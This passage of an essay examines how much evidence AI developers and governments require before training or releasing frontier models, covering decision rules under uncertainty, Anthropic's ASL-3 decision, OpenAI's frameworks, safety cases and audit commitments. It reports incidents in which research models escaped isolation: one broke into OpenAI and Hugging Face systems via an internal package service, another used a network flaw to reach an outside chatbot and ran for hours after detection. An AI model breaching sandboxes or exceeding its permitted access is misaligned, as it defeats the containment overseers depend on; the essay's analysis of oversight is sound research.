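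In Hill's proposal, higher stakes change which set of probabilities the engineer uses but leave the sets themselves the same, so it isn't credal pragmatism. It also doesn't simply make people more alarmed. If the engineer had tried the test on a million systems, all her sets would be narrow and the higher stakes would make little difference. Hill thinks the cautiousness coefficient reflects a value judgement. Experts could therefore supply the sets and a minister could decide how cautious to be, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to supply probabilities and leave the decision to others.

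Hill's approach also avoids the simplest version of the sure loss that Hannah suffered when her credence fell from 0.8 to 0.6. She would keep 0.8 as her best guess and might use a range from 0.6 to 0.9 when the stakes were high. A ticket that pays $5 if the claim is false would then be worth only 0.1 × $5 = 50 cents to her, so she would refuse to pay $2 for it. Every range she used would include 0.8, so the most she would pay for the two tickets could never total more than $5.

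But this assumes she values each ticket separately. Suppose she already has the first ticket and uses the wide range to judge everything she owns. The first ticket alone is worth $3 at worst, while both together guarantee her $5, so she would pay almost $2 for the second and could lose nearly a dollar whatever happens. Hill accepts that approaches like this face objections about sequences of choices, but thinks their advantages when evidence is poor matter more.

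The engineer could have a similar problem. If she treats the test as a minor decision, she will use her best guess, expect to release the system if it passes, and give up 0.2 units to run the test. But if the system passes, she will treat the release as a major decision, use the wide range and hold the system back, so the test could never have changed what she did. To avoid this, she should judge the test and the release together as one high-stakes plan. In the worst case, that plan has an expected value of about −1.3 units, so she should look for a test she understands better.

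Someone who prefers ordinary expected value can also object that Hill counts the stakes twice, because the calculation already includes the 10,000 units before the stakes widen the range. Hill could reply that the range is wider because the evidence is weak, and that weak evidence matters more when a mistake would be worse. Better probabilities can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to make decisions.

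With AI, it is also hard to know where the widest set should end. If it has to include every expert's estimate, it will run from almost zero to Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and anyone using the worst-case rule will in effect adopt his figure whenever a catastrophe is the main danger. Waiting can have a bad worst case too. Suppose that if the engineer's company waits, a careless rival may release a more dangerous system, with an expected loss of anywhere from 0 to 5 units. The worst case for waiting is then −5, while the worst case for releasing is still −1.2, so under the same cautious rule she should release.

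## What proof of safety do AI developers and governments ask for?

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it knew how dangerous the model was. Anthropic was concerned that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model reaches a certain level of ability in this area. The policy also requires them if Anthropic hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold, for example because the tests were inconclusive.

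Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic was applying a stricter standard of proof, without claiming that harm was more likely. It had already concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, and it said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were unnecessary. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* said Opus 4 hadn't technically passed the threshold, but Anthropic hadn't claimed to know that.

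The protections were a fairly small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic expected them to use moderately more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, and it also put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Suppose the total burden was 1 unit, and the protections would prevent an expected loss of 50 units if the model was over the threshold. (The numbers in this section are invented unless they come with a source.) The protections would then be worthwhile if the chance that the model was over the threshold was above 2%, so Anthropic could sensibly have added them while being 95% confident that they were unnecessary.

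Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, but this was harder for outsiders to check. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its May 2025 policy didn't publicly do so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. That may excuse the missing definition, but it is still difficult to judge whether a model is safely below an unpublished threshold.

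### When OpenAI calls a model "High" or "Critical"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently." If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must meet this requirement during development, whether or not it plans a release, so it needs evidence of safety earlier. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are good enough, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

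OpenAI has also put models in the High class before it was sure they belonged there. In July 2025 it did this for ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. That December, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was treating new models the same way while it strengthened them for defensive cybersecurity work. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means adopting a claim as a working premise whether or not one believes it. For example, someone can plan as though it will rain while thinking that it probably won't.

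OpenAI's decisions about a later model, Astra, also show a change in belief. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* stated, "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI became more confident that the model was dangerous because of the tests, not because a cyberattack would be so harmful.

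Company statements don't always distinguish how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese says its safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". "Risk" here could mean either or both. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected loss, but a test that brings the first chance down to 1% may be useless for showing that the second is below 0.1%. It would help if companies reported probability and severity separately.

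### Safety cases and staged reviews

In aviation and nuclear power, companies often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

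Two months later came OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. There is a detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release. The company relies on different protections at each stage:

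| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Real work, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Anyone's tasks | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

"Alignment" here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training, so it isolates the model. In the terms used earlier, the company avoids relying on the claim that the model is well behaved until it has better evidence.

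Isolating a model can also justify training it further, even if no one becomes more confident that it is safe. The engineer from earlier had a credence of 0.999 that her system was safe, but needed 0.9999 because she stood to gain 1 unit if it was safe and lose 10,000 if it wasn't. Suppose she only wants to train the system further, for the same gain, behind barriers that would stop 95% of catastrophes. Her expected loss if the system is dangerous falls to 500, and the reliance threshold falls to about 0.998. Her credence is above that, so she can go ahead. If the barriers would stop only 80% of catastrophes, the threshold is about 0.9995 and she can't. Much of her safety case would therefore have to be about the barriers.

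It would also have to consider whether one fault could defeat several barriers. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Adding a 1% chance of a single fault that opens all three raises that to about 1.1%, which is 11 times as high. Something like this happened to OpenAI in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, one of its research models broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the model used the same internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and to get onto the internet.

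In another failure in September, an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and it has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case written before September could have been right that the monitoring would catch an escape, but failed to account for how long the agent would keep running afterwards.

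### Limits that loosen and bans that wait for agreement

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the proposal as saying that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place." This puts the burden of proof on developers without assigning a probability to disaster.

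Altman and Brockman give a reason for thinking the danger is real, warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. This pledge commits them only to thinking that losing control would be worse than not building the technology, so it doesn't settle how confident they must be that people would keep control before they go ahead. If losing control would be exactly as bad as success would be good, a credence of just over 50% would be enough. If it would be 10,000 times as bad, they would need about 99.99%.

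Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They don't specify where the threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a model could clearly fail a test of whether people can monitor it. But the objection is good if each company decides for itself what counts as failing.

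The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, and wasn't responding to a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A fixed wait isn't a standard of proof, because it ends whatever anyone finds. It is useful only if people spend the time on tests that could lead them to wait longer.

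The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much stricter standard. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They mention human extinction as one of several concerns but give no probability for it, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%.

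Scientists might fail to reach this consensus even if they agreed on all the facts. Suppose every expert gives a planned superintelligence a 0.5% chance of escaping control, but half of them count any risk below 1% as safe, while the other half would accept no more than 0.01%. They have the same credence but disagree about whether the plan is safe. More research might not help, because their disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. The signatories could avoid this problem by naming a maximum risk and asking for a consensus that the actual risk is lower.

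### Can anyone meet the standard?

Critics can object that some of these standards are impossible to meet. Nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before somebody builds one, so a prohibition that lasts until scientists are confident might last forever. The campaigner from earlier, with his credence of 0.95 in doom, had good reason to prefer a pause that governments could lift to a permanent ban. The prohibition is more like the pause if scientists could one day reach a consensus. Otherwise it is in effect a permanent ban, and its supporters need to show that the benefits of such a ban outweigh its drawbacks. Companies also have no reason to collect evidence for a standard that nobody can meet.

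The code for safety research that Navaie proposed in July 2026 faces the same objection. Navaie asks for stronger evidence when a failure would be worse, and wants researchers to scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. Researchers can follow this advice about testing without believing that the claims are false. But Navaie also wants them to treat any chance of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until they have analysed it exhaustively. Since he accepts that testing can never fully prove such a system safe, it is unclear when the analysis would be exhaustive enough.

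He replies with a comparison to medicine. Clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient or remove all risk, but they have made claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge. Similarly, the code is meant only to make the evidence easier for outsiders to check, not to certify that any system is safe. This is a good answer for research papers, which can be useful without settling whether to release anything, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to release a system. Drug regulators have to decide at some point that the evidence is good enough, and they can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. It may be impossible to withdraw a superintelligence that has escaped control. A standard for releasing AI therefore needs a threshold of evidence that developers could reach, and the threshold should be higher when a mistake would be harder to undo.

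### Why not copy aviation?

Aircraft designers have such a stopping point in their target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not borrow this figure for AI, because accident records are lacking and the behaviour and uses of AI systems keep changing. Even in aviation, designers argue that they meet the target rather than measuring the failure rate.

A catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per hour is very hard to measure. If a system runs for *n* hours without a catastrophe, and its failure rate is constant, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or roughly 340,000 years. AI has an advantage over aircraft here, because a company running a million copies of a system could accumulate those hours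 in about four months.

But the copies would all have the same faults. If the system would turn dangerous only when it had a real chance to escape, a million copies answering homework questions would provide almost no evidence about that danger. The company would also probably update the system during the four months, and users would find new things to do with it, so the early hours might be poor evidence about the later ones. Copying the number from aviation would therefore give a false impression of precision.

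### Who checks the evidence?

Under Navaie's code, researchers who make a major safety claim would have to commission at least one independent attempt to prove them wrong. None of the ten alignment papers in his pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the paper's central claim. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk in some detail, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests.

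The sample was only ten papers, and Navaie classified them all himself. The 95% confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, and he argues that the practice isn't common even at the top of this range. That seems fair if "common" means more than about a quarter of papers, but if one paper in ten had been independently verified, a random sample of ten would still have about a 35% chance of including none. The measure may also be too strict, because a paper can't usually cite a replication that others carry out after reading it. Navaie is working on a study of at least 30 papers, with a second person to classify them.

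Good evidence may also reach governments too late. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on weak evidence, their rules may be ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, people may be unprotected when the harm comes. The report notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It doesn't recommend particular policies or suggest that policymakers should think a danger more likely because it is severe.

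Some governments already have rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit both. Under the European code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must include a safety margin. A safety margin, like the stricter standard that Anthropic used for Opus 4, makes companies act sooner without changing their estimate of the danger.

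In the United States, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The accord at first had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed that by December 31 they will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

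None of these commitments specifies how unlikely harm must be, or how strong the evidence must be, before a company releases a model. They also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors are due to be hired a month before the standards have to be in place, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had followed all its rules, even if those rules would allow it to release a dangerous system. The audits would be more informative if the auditors could also run their own tests and publish the results.
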